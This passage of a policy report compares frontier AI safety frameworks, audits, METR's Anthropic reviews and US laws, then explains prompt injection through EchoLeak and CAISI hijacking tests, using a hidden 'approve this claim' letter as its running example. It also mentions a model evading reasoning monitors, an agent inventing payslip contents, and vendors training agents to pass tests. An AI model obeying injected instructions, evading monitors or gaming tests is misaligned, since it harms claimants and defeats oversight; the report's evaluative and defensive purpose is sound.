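| Host security | At least its present protections for weights, with stronger ones recommended to the whole industry | Security controls for models at the High level or above | Security levels matched to capability levels, including a new "Level 2+" |
| Capability | Thresholds for known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, sabotage, and automated research | High and Critical levels for biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI self-improvement | Critical Capability Levels, with Tracked Capability Levels added in some domains |
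| Behavior | Part of the evidence that a model won't commit sabotage | Safeguards against misaligned models, but no threshold for behavior | Misalignment shares a risk domain with AI research |
| Misuse | Filters, access controls and a search for jailbreaks | Safeguards before release | Mitigations tied to capability levels |

Anthropic's column needs careful reading because the company's policy contains two sets of measures. Anthropic plans to take the first set regardless of what its competitors do. It thinks the whole industry should take the second, which it says it "cannot commit to following" alone. For a model that could stand in for the scarce experts needed to develop a novel biological weapon, the industry recommendation is roughly Level 4 on a five-level security scale from RAND, a research organization. Level 4 security should stop most hacking operations by leading states. For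 such a model, Anthropic itself promises only protections at least as strong as its present ones.

Anthropic separated the two sets in February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company previously committed to pause development and release if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next capability level. It now commits to delay its most capable models only in certain circumstances, such as when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. Anthropic argues that if only careful developers paused, those with the weakest protections would determine the pace of AI development.

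That could well happen, but Stelling and colleagues warn that when companies judge their own risk against their competitors', they may all lower their standards together. Anthropic also decides for itself whether the conditions for a delay are met. Google DeepMind's framework has a similar weakness. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the framework's latest version, welcomes the new capability and security levels but finds that the company still relies on internal judgment, with limited accountability to outsiders.

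Brundage and colleagues compared which risks existing policies and laws cover, and found that company policies fully cover information security but only partly cover misuse and unintended behavior. They compared only which risks are covered, so a policy could fully cover theft of model weights and still set a weak standard for preventing it. One likely reason for the partial coverage is that companies write their thresholds for catastrophes, and individual cases of ordinary fraud, stalking and wrong benefit decisions do too little damage to reach them.

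### Capability in place of misuse

Many thresholds describe what a model can do in language that suggests misuse. Anthropic's first one, for example, covers only whether a model could "significantly help" people with basic technical training make and use a chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic considers the users and the safeguards later, when it argues that its protections are adequate.

Testing capability before studying misuse makes sense, because a low result makes further work on misuse largely unnecessary. After a high result, misuse still has to be studied. In the chemical part of Amazon's planning study, expert-level instruction brought no material uplift. A threshold based on the quality of instruction would therefore have required safeguards, while one based on uplift would not. A framework could call either threshold "chemical capability".

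A dangerous skill may also have no threshold. None of Anthropic's four thresholds covers hacking, although Anthropic gave hacking skill as its reason for restricting Mythos Preview. OpenAI has thresholds for hacking but not for sabotage. If the two companies built identical models, a tester could report that one had crossed a threshold and the other hadn't.

The frameworks are vague about how good safeguards have to be once a model crosses a threshold. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that OpenAI's sections on safeguards generally don't specify a level of assurance, which makes the framework a weak commitment. Anthropic recommends "a strong argument" that attackers won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, whether they use its products or steal the weights. Including both routes is an improvement, because refusals don't protect against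 stolen weights. But the policy sets no numerical standard for a strong argument, so honest reviewers could disagree about whether an argument qualifies.

### Where behavior comes in

A model's behavior is almost never a trigger in these frameworks. The closest is Anthropic's sabotage threshold, which applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets. The threshold depends on whether such a system could plausibly carry out catastrophic sabotage if it tried. The system's tendencies matter only at the next stage, where Anthropic lists evidence that a model lacks "the propensity to deceive, manipulate, or sabotage" alongside monitoring, restrictions and tests of whether the model could commit sabotage unnoticed. Anthropic expects that the first safety arguments may rely heavily on what the model can't do.

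OpenAI's framework tracks only capabilities, though according to the post on the framework, version 2 takes misalignment inside the company much more seriously than version 1 did. OpenAI's practice may have moved ahead of its framework since then. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes alignment tests and close monitoring for internal use, then protection against misuse and misalignment at release.

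Google DeepMind has merged misalignment and AI research into one risk domain. Grouping them makes some sense, because a model that does much of a company's research has many chances to corrupt it. But a result for the combined domain could mean that the model is a skilled researcher, that it is untrustworthy, or both.

Using capability as the trigger lets a company assume the worst about any sufficiently capable model instead of trusting a clean test record. This is useful because evaluation awareness makes good behavior hard to establish. But the trigger ignores differences a buyer would care about. Mythos 5 and Opus 5.5 would cross the same thresholds if they were equally capable, despite their very different records in AISI's audit.

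### Scoring twelve frameworks

Stelling and colleagues compared the twelve frameworks with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They wrote 65 weighted criteria and scored each company on every criterion, giving quotations and reasons for all 780 scores. The companies' overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere, a Canadian AI company, to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

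The table divides the results into four areas. The "best of each" column shows what a company would have scored by copying the strongest commitment any of the twelve made on each criterion.

| Area | Median company | Best of each |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analyzing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

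Most companies scored near zero for commitments to look for unknown risks, and all scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would accept. Many relied on words such as "severe" without saying how to measure severity.

The criteria for treatment distinguish three kinds of measure. Containment protects the weights, deployment measures prevent misuse, and assurance processes provide positive evidence of safety in case the other two are not enough. These correspond fairly well to host security, misuse and behavior, respectively. Assurance against loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system, was the weakest of the three. Companies mostly described research they hoped to do, and ten of the twelve scored 10% or less for stating the assumptions their assurance measures depend on.

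A company that monitors a model's written reasoning assumes that the reasoning reveals what the model is doing. If the company has written that assumption down, it knows which part of its argument is weakened when a model such as GPT-6 Astra evades the monitors.

The scores measure companies' written promises. A company may do more or less than its framework requires, and a promise earns credit whether or not the promised measure works. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have replaced the framework versions that were in force in 2025. Anthropic's changes could raise or lower its score, since it added regular risk reports but gave up its general commitment to pause.

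### A threshold met by expectation

Anthropic's threshold for automated research can be met in two ways. The first is that its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The second is that the company observes or expects AI progress at twice the normal rate, automation is plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the increase, and the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

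Progress compounds, so doubling its rate has a large effect. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, so a model's effective scale grows by a factor of 9. At double the rate, the company would make two years' progress in one, and effective scale would grow by a factor of 81 (9²).

On November 10, 2026, Anthropic announced in an amended prospectus for its share sale that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic had judged, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.2 did not meet it, in a system card dated one day earlier. The two statements are compatible because the system card is about one model and the prospectus is about where the company's research is heading.

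Counting expectations makes sense because faster progress shows up in benchmark scores only after the research behind it is over. A company that waited for the scores would adopt its precautions late. Anthropic has admitted that it noticed a past acceleration only afterwards.

Observation had not settled whether the threshold had been met either. In August, Anthropic put the acceleration below the threshold factor of 2. METR read the unredacted report and calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been met by mid-July, but the result was so close that lowering the estimate of normal progress by 2% would change the answer.

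Outsiders can't check an expectation. Anthropic kept METR from publishing some material, including its forecasts for future models, on the grounds that the material could help other developers move faster. Zinner notes that the prospectus doesn't specify which models Anthropic has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when. The announcement is still more believable than a reassuring forecast would be, because it brings Anthropic extra duties. But it was written for investors, who may also welcome faster research.

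Some of those duties may not apply yet. Anthropic promises outside review of any heavily redacted risk report that covers a "highly capable" model, defined as one that crosses the research threshold. It has announced that it met the threshold as a company, but the announcement did not name a model that did. The policy's summary table promises outside review once the threshold is met, but a footnote states that the table creates no separate plans.

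Even a fully documented doubling would not show a buyer whether any particular model is secure, well behaved or easy to misuse, though a certifier could use it to estimate how quickly today's findings will go out of date. Anthropic also seems to regard pace as a separate subject, since EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company is preparing another framework for it.

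### Perplexity as a limit

OpenAI has suggested a simpler measure. On November 30, 2026, its leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Pachocki suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text.

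To calculate it, a tester shows the model a passage one token at a time and records the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. For *N* tokens with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ,

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*N*).

If the probabilities for four tokens are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, their product is 1/256 and the perplexity is 4. This means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens, and a lower perplexity is better.

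Perplexity has some advantages over the tests that frameworks use now. It doesn't need human graders, an invented scenario or a tester who knows how to draw out the model's full capability. A company can also calculate it early, before turning a model into a product.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on December 4. He published Anthropic's own perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game, and that a perplexity limit would push companies that reached it towards more reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for completing tasks rather than for predicting text, so a model can learn to plan a break-in or use a new tool while its perplexity stays the same or even gets worse.

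Averaging can also hide a new capability. Suppose one token in a 10,000-token program decides whether an attack works, and the old model gave that token a probability of 1% while the new one gives it 99%. The new model can now write the attack, but if nothing else changes, its perplexity falls only from 4 to about 3.998.

Perplexity might work as a signal that a model needs closer testing, because large drops have usually come with broad gains in ability. But it would be a poor limit on danger, because two models could have the same score even if one ran on a poorly secured server, had learned to lie about its work, or had no filters.

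### Laws that require frameworks

Companies began publishing frameworks voluntarily, and GovAI notes that these became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of advanced models to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework has to explain how the developer decides whether a model's capabilities could cause a catastrophe, how it reduces that risk and how it protects unreleased weights. It must also cover models used inside the company, including the risk that a model will get around human oversight. The framework therefore has to address host security, capability, behavior and misuse, but only for catastrophes, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

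According to Stelling and colleagues, a developer that violates its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million, but what counts as a violation is unclear. They found that most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions like pausing development. A company that has promised only to consider a pause can hardly break that promise, so the law may constrain companies with the vaguest frameworks least.

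New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. California allows 15 days. Neither law sets a standard that a model must meet before release. Illinois goes further and will require outside audits from 2028.

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic" risks. A provider can show that it complies by signing a Code of Practice and giving its framework to the EU's AI Office. OpenAI (2026) published a second framework in May to explain how its practices fit the Code and California's law. The *Frontier Governance Framework* sets risk tiers for harmful manipulation and loss of control, neither of which is a tracked category in OpenAI's main framework. Readers therefore have to check both documents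 to see which risks OpenAI measures.

The Code separates the questions better than either state law does. Its safety and security chapter lists sources of risk under three headings. "Capabilities" include hacking and automated research. "Propensities" are a model's tendencies, such as deceiving people or resisting changes to its goals. "Affordances" are what the setting provides, such as tools, users and human oversight.

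The Code's headings don't match the four questions exactly. It puts unreliable performance under propensities, so misreading a payslip and inventing one would count as the same kind of fault in an agent. Its third heading combines weak protection against theft with the number and motives of people who might misuse the model. The Code later covers host security separately, requiring companies to specify which attackers they intend to keep out.

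The separation weakens when companies set their risk tiers, the Code's version of thresholds. The Code requires companies to define the tiers in terms of capabilities and lets them add propensities. A signatory could therefore test its model's behavior thoroughly and still have tiers that don't depend on the results. The benefits agency may not be able to see those results, because the full reports go to the AI Office and companies must publish summaries only where these are needed to assess or reduce systemic risk.

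## What do outside audits and management certificates add?

An agency that can't read a company's confidential reports can ask whether somebody independent has read them. Outside auditors sometimes see evidence that a company leaves out of its system cards and framework, but many examine how the company is run without testing its models.

### Three documents a vendor might send

The benefits vendor might answer the agency's questions with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, a SOC 2 report and a HITRUST certificate.

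ISO/IEC 42001 is a 2023 international standard for "AI management systems", the policies, roles and procedures an organization uses to manage its work with AI. To earn the certificate, a company has to set objectives, assess its AI's risks and effects on people, assign responsibilities, check its own performance and fix the problems it finds. The company chooses its own risk criteria and can leave out controls the standard lists if it explains why. An outside certification body then reads the records and interviews staff. Certificates usually last three years, with a smaller audit each year.

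A SOC 2 report is an accounting firm's opinion on the controls at a company that handles other people's data. It always covers security, and the company can add availability, confidentiality, privacy and "processing integrity". A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date. For a Type 2 report, the accountants also test whether the controls worked over a period of months and list any exceptions they found.

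Processing integrity comes closest to capability because it concerns whether a system processes data completely and accurately. An accountant might check that the benefits vendor reviews a sample of drafts every week, as its procedures require, but this check does not involve rescoring the drafts.

HITRUST, an organization whose security framework is common in American health care, has a certificate for AI systems. According to HITRUST, a provider has to meet up to 44 AI-specific requirements aimed at 13 threats. Some of these threats are old ones that AI makes worse, while others are new, such as prompt injection. An assessor could therefore ask what happens when a claimant hides "approve this claim" in a letter to the benefits agent. The assessment covers the model and its platform as well as the usual servers. The certificate lasts one or two years, depending on the general security assessment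 that comes with it.

HITRUST is unusually frank about the limits of its certificate, which it describes as "Focused on a key AI risk (security), but not every AI risk". The certificate doesn't cover fairness and bias, privacy matters such as consent to the use of training data, or safety, by which HITRUST means making sure the system doesn't harm individuals. An agent that wrongly refused a third of all claims could hold the certificate. It also leaves out the risks of an organization's own staff using AI, so an assessor wouldn't ask whether the caseworkers read the drafts they sign.

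HITRUST calls its certificate a complement to ISO/IEC 42001, which mainly covers a company's processes. The standard requires a company to plan how it will test its AI, so an auditor would expect to find records of the vendor's payslip trials. But it doesn't set a limit on the number of invented payslips.

A buyer should check what a vendor says is certified. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers an organization's AI management system, so a vendor can accurately say "Our AI management system is certified to ISO/IEC 42001" but not "Our agent is ISO 42001 certified". When Anthropic announced its own certificate in January 2025, the headline called it certification "for responsible AI", which a hurried reader could take as a finding about Claude's behavior, although the text correctly described a certificate for the company's AI management system. "SOC 2 certified" is also wrong, since a SOC 2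 report is an opinion. The report may contain exceptions, so the agency should ask for all of it.

### How thoroughly did anyone check?

An audit finding can look the same whether the auditor spent three days on it or three months. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make the difference visible. The last column gives their estimates from January 2026.

| Level | Duration | Access | What the auditors take on trust | When feasible |
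|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a system, plus a little internal information | Most of what the company tells them | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some of the inner workings of key systems, samples of training logs, decision records, interviews across departments | That the samples are typical and nobody is actively deceiving them | Early to mid-2026 |
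| AAL-3, high | Several years | Every model in full, with authority to examine any decision | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Everything above, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | That nobody has found a completely new way to cheat | Possibly late 2027 |

The dates for the top two levels assumed large investments that had not yet begun. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They roughly estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year.

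Auditors at the lower two levels can catch mistakes but are less likely to catch fraud. An AAL-2 auditor might notice that a company published only its best test results, but would probably miss a secret training run. Brundage and colleagues want someone other than the audited company to pay the auditor at AAL-3. They think AAL-4 might eventually be needed to verify an AI agreement between the United States and China, where each side would expect the other to cheat.

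A level describes how thoroughly someone checked a claim, not what the claim was or how well the company did. An auditor could conclude with high assurance that the safeguards are terrible. Suppose the benefits agency could have either an AAL-3 finding that the vendor's weights are secure against theft or an AAL-1 finding that the agent asks for missing payslips. If the agency is worried about wrongful refusals, the AAL-1 finding is more useful, even though the evidence behind it is much weaker.

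Audits at higher levels are broader as well as deeper. An AAL-1 audit mostly concerns one system, while an AAL-3 audit covers the whole company. A buyer might assume that an AAL-3 audit covered their own question, even though the auditors spent the extra years on training runs and computing hardware. An audit report should therefore state the audited claim next to the level.

### What METR saw at Anthropic

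METR, the evaluator that helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. Its work in the fall of 2026 shows that the terms of a review can vary a lot, even between the same two organizations.

METR (2026) based its short evaluation of Mythos 5.1 mainly on information from Anthropic and ran a few tests of its own. Jurkovic and colleagues call their review of the August report's misalignment section "relatively lightweight". METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the deepest of the three, examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

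| Published | What METR had | Anthropic's power over the text |
|---|---|---|
| September: Mythos 5.1 | Ten business days of queries, scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview | It could review and edit the summary before METR signed off |
| October: misalignment | The internal version of the risk report | It could veto or redact the review, and did neither |
| November: acceleration | Eleven weeks, extensive internal data and about 15 interviews | It could redact non-public information, and did |

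A press release could describe all three as "independently reviewed by METR". The September evaluation resembles AAL-1. The November assessment is closer to AAL-2 in its length, internal data and interviews, but it doesn't fit the scale exactly. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR neither requested nor received access to try the unreleased models.

The clearest benefit of access was that METR could compare Anthropic's public and private statements. The public version of the August report put the speedup from AI below a factor of 2. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and described that estimate as more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR, which had arrived at 1.97, suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

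In this sense, the August report understated the acceleration. The public sentence was defensible because a factor of 1.97 is less than 2, and SiliconANGLE reported that Anthropic had also admitted to being less confident than before that it was below the threshold. But a reader of the public report would not have known how close the figure was to 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, and also says it is plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

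Access to data on unreleased models also made it much harder to argue that there had been one jump, at Mythos Preview, and no other change in pace. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could argue this. METR estimated that by October, Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

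That estimate is uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR's finding was also about tasks with clear answers, and much research isn't like that. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) leaves out this limit when it opens by stating that Anthropic is developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year ago.

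Reviews can also prompt a company to revise its argument. METR (2026) reviewed two versions of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, dated February 11 and March 3, and expected the public report to be updated to match the second. In a review of the February risk report, METR objected that Anthropic's argument missed the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. Anthropic's August report lists an updated threshold for automated research among its changes, though METR's objection may not have been the reason.

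### What the redactions hid

METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions. Mowshowitz reports that the redacted material includes the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow progress. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, and readers would want to check that finding more than almost any other.

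Anthropic's concern about helping other developers move faster is serious, because publishing the evidence could increase the risk that METR was studying. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

Under the terms, METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether a finding depended on it. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know where the gaps are. They still have to trust METR's reading of the evidence, but that is better than having to trust Anthropic's, because METR isn't selling the models.

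METR's position has its own weaknesses. Anthropic could decline METR's individual requests for information. Brundage and colleagues recommend that when a company refuses access without a good reason, auditors should draw an adverse conclusion, as financial auditors do. An evaluator that depends on the company's invitation may hesitate to draw one. After an earlier review, METR also warned that its practices would not hold up against a developer trying to game them.

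### What official schemes ask an assessor to judge

Governments have started to ask for outside assessments too. The table compares three American schemes.

| | Illinois SB 315 | White House Accord | Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binding on large frontier developers | Voluntary | Voluntary for developers |
| Assessor | An independent auditor whom the developer hires | An outside auditor whom the company hires | Federal agencies, with the final decision left to the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) |
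| What the assessor judges | Compliance with the law and the company's own framework, along with its internal controls | Mainly the company's controls | The model's hacking ability |
| Timing | Yearly from 2028 | Auditors by December 31, 2026; minimum control standards by January 31, 2027 | Signed June 2, 2026 |

The Illinois law is the most detailed. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire a third party each year for "an independent audit of compliance with the requirements of this Section". Those requirements include writing, publishing and following a safety framework. The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied, describe any material deviations and assess the internal controls in detail, including whether senior staff have real authority. The law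 doesn't require the auditor to test a model.

It might still lead an auditor to look at evidence about models. The same section forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. An auditor who checked this thoroughly would have to compare the developer's public statements with its internal test results, much as METR did in November. The law gives the auditor access to unredacted documents, although the developer may restrict note-taking or require the auditor to read them on its premises.

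The law also gives the auditor some independence. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the result. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, as providers do under FedRAMP. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a copy of it and a summary. It may redact trade secrets and security details, even from the copy it shows state officials on request.

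The Illinois law requires an annual audit of developers' compliance, as *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) correctly reports. A large developer must also publish summaries of its own risk assessments by the time it releases a model, but the law sets no result that those assessments must reach. Some descriptions make the law sound much stricter. The headline of DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) calls Illinois the first state to require "third-party audits of AI models". PYMNTS's *Illinois Governor Signs AI Safety Regulation Requiring Yearly LLM Audits* says the law forces companies to prove that their most powerful systems are safe before release.

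The White House Accord is harder to classify. Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed it in September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which suggests that the auditor will mainly judge how the company supervises itself. But the White House has used broader language, as in the headline *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). An audit of controls could be completed without the evidence about a model's behavior or misuse potential that monitoring its safety would require.

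The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports a plan under which companies need outside auditors by the end of December. The minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the first auditors may sign their contracts before they know what they are supposed to measure against. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering making the framework binding, which could make the standards more important.

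Executive Order 14409 is the only one of the three schemes that centers on testing the model. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains that national security officials will build a classified benchmark for hacking skill. A model that meets a classified threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The government then asks the developer for up to 30 days of access before the model goes to "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure.

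This is a capability test, and a high score leads to earlier government access rather than a failing grade. A score below the threshold doesn't mean anyone has approved the model. The benchmark wouldn't show whether the model is easy to misuse for fraud or whether it invents payslips.

The public can't examine the test. The Federation also objects that the director of the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outsider can catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centers act as independent assessors, since they don't depend on AI developers for money. In September, the advocacy group ARI (2026) sent the president a coalition letter asking for the framework to be published. Keeping the test questions secret is reasonable, because publishing the hacking tasks would help developers train for the test and might help attackers. Secrecy is harder to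 justify for the rules on who decides and how a developer can dispute the decision.

### Can an audit keep up with the models?

The best argument for auditing processes is that models change too quickly to audit each one. A vendor that updates its agent every six weeks releases about nine versions a year. If an auditor spends three months on one version, the vendor will have released two newer ones by the time the report is ready. But a yearly audit of the vendor's release procedure is relevant to all nine. CDEI found the same tension in cybersecurity, where more detailed certificates tend to expire sooner. One way to manage this is to focus on the whole system rather than individual measurements.

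Process audits can also find failures that model tests miss. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a lapse that Anthropic disclosed in its August report. From May 2025 to April 2026, filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon did not run on the contractors' conversations. Someone testing the filters on an ordinary account could have found them working. To discover the lapse, an auditor would have had to list every way to access the models and check which ones had a working filter.

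Audits other than process audits can also keep pace with new model versions. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to match the frequency of each check to how quickly its subject changes. They suggest reviewing governance once or twice a year, reviewing releases and incidents as they occur, and using automated monitoring for things that can change daily, such as a system's filters and responses. Automated tests of the model could easily keep up with nine versions a year. They would need more computing power than a process check such as a yearly interview with the head of safety, and someone would still have to check that the company runs them.

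The main objection to process audits is that a company can pass one by following a weak policy. Suppose the benefits vendor's policy is to run the payslip trials before every release and record the results. A new version invents the payslip in a fifth of the trials. The vendor records this, releases the version and passes its audit, because the policy never specified what result would stop a release.

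A compliance audit can reward weak promises. If one company makes fifty specific commitments and keeps forty-eight, its auditor reports two deviations. A competitor that makes five vague commitments and keeps them all gets a clean report, though it may have done far less. The Illinois law reduces this problem a little by requiring a framework to address ten subjects, from capability thresholds to the security of unreleased weights. But each developer defines its own thresholds, so an auditor could find full compliance with a threshold that no model is likely to reach.

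Outside standards would help, so the minimum control standards due in January matter more than the December hiring deadline. A buyer can also make a required test result part of the procedure the vendor must follow. The benefits agency's contract could require the vendor to run 5,000 missing-payslip trials on every new version and to withhold any version that invents a payslip's contents more than five times. An auditor who confirmed that the vendor had followed this rule would give the agency current evidence about the agent's behavior. A version that only just passed could still have a true invention rate of about 0.2%, by the arithmetic used earlier for test records. The present agent, with ten inventions in 5,000 trials, would fail. The agency should supply the test files itself and keep them secret, because a vendor that saw them in advance might train the agent to pass.

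## Which failures fall between the questions, and would one combined certificate catch them?

An agent that passed every payslip trial could still approve a false claim because the claimant had hidden an instruction in a letter. Separate tests of host security, capability, behavior and misuse can all miss this failure. Nobody would have broken into a server, and no caseworker would have tried to misuse the agent. The agent would have been able to decide the claim correctly, and probably would have done so without the letter.

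A single certificate for the whole system would help if the certifier tested the parts working together, but not if the certifier only merged the results of separate tests.

### Instructions hidden in data

An application built on a language model usually combines the developer's instructions and the material to be processed in one text, the prompt. In a prompt injection, an attacker puts words in that material that the model may treat as an instruction. The attacker doesn't need an account, only a way to get text into the prompt, such as an email, a web page or a benefits form.

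SQL injection, an older attack, looks similar to prompt injection. When a website builds a database command from what a visitor types, an attacker can type text that the database runs as part of the command. Developers can reliably prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so the database never runs the text. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) that language models have no such separation, because they only predict the next token from all the text so far. Developers can train a model to prioritize their instructions, or mark which parts of the prompt are data, but these measures only make attacks harder, and prompt injection may never have a complete fix.

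David C describes a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that an attacker tricks into using its greater access for the attacker. Since a model will sometimes be tricked, developers should limit what it can do when that happens. If the remaining risk is too high, a language model may be the wrong tool.

The best-documented case in an office assistant is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that became public in June 2025. Reddy and Gujral, in *EchoLeak*, explain that an outsider could extract data by sending one crafted email, without the recipient clicking on anything. The attack got past Microsoft's prompt injection filter and its removal of links. Microsoft rated the flaw critical and fixed it. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) reported no evidence that anyone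 had exploited it maliciously.

Copilot can read a company's emails, files and chats, and TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* notes that Microsoft built it to follow strict permissions. Copilot could have passed a test of those permissions, because it was allowed to read the data it leaked. A capability test would have confirmed that it understood email. Behavioral tests without an attacker would not have included the crafted message that caused the leak, and misuse tests with ordinary accounts would have missed the sender, who had no account.

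A certifier can fill this gap by testing for prompt injection directly, as OpenAI does in its system cards and HITRUST does in its AI certificate. But a requirement that no attack succeed would be useless for comparing models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents based on 13 leading models. Every model was hijacked at least once, but attacks succeeded far more often against some models than others. More capable models weren't always more resistant.

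The contest also showed that attacks developed against resistant models often worked on less resistant ones, but not the other way around. A certifier who reused attacks collected from less resistant models could therefore make a resistant one look safer than it is. The certifier should develop new attacks against the system under test, since a real attacker would do the same.

### The same weights on a safer server

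A buyer who distrusts a foreign AI company might download its model's weights and run them on a secure US cloud service. The buyer's data would then go to the US host rather than the developer. But the model would still respond to a malicious email in the same way, because its weights would be the same.

CAISI evaluated three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that agents based on R1-0528, the most secure of the three, were on average 12 times more likely than leading US models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from their task. In a simulated workplace, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malicious software and gave away login details.

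CAISI ran the weights locally rather than through DeepSeek's own service, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. The results therefore apply to much the same arrangement the cautious buyer has in mind. If the vendor ran the benefits agent on R1-0528 in a certified US data center, DeepSeek would not receive the case files. But a claimant's letter could still cause the agent to email those files to a stranger through an email tool the agency had approved.

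The announcement deserves some caution because it promotes American AI and gives the ratio of 12 without the underlying rates. The ratio could reflect an increase from 1% to 12% or from 5% to 60%, which would matter very differently to a buyer.

Later evaluations also show that such a finding can quickly go out of date. CAISI tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April 2026 but reported only its capability and cost. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) included hijacking tests of another Chinese model. None of 31 public attacks worked on GLM-5.2. Against attacks that an automated system adapted to each model, it resisted longer than the other open models tested, including DeepSeek V4, but not as long as the closed US models. The 2025 result therefore does not apply to all Chinese models.

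The July comparison also involved more than the models themselves. CAISI tested the closed US models with their companies' outer safeguards switched on but ran GLM-5.2 on its own cloud servers without adding any, so part of the US advantage may come from those safeguards. CAISI warns that tests through the Chinese developers' own services might give different results, especially for security. A new host can therefore make a system more resistant by adding filters or less resistant by leaving out the developer's, but a secure data center alone doesn't change the system's resistance.

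### An agent with a valid password

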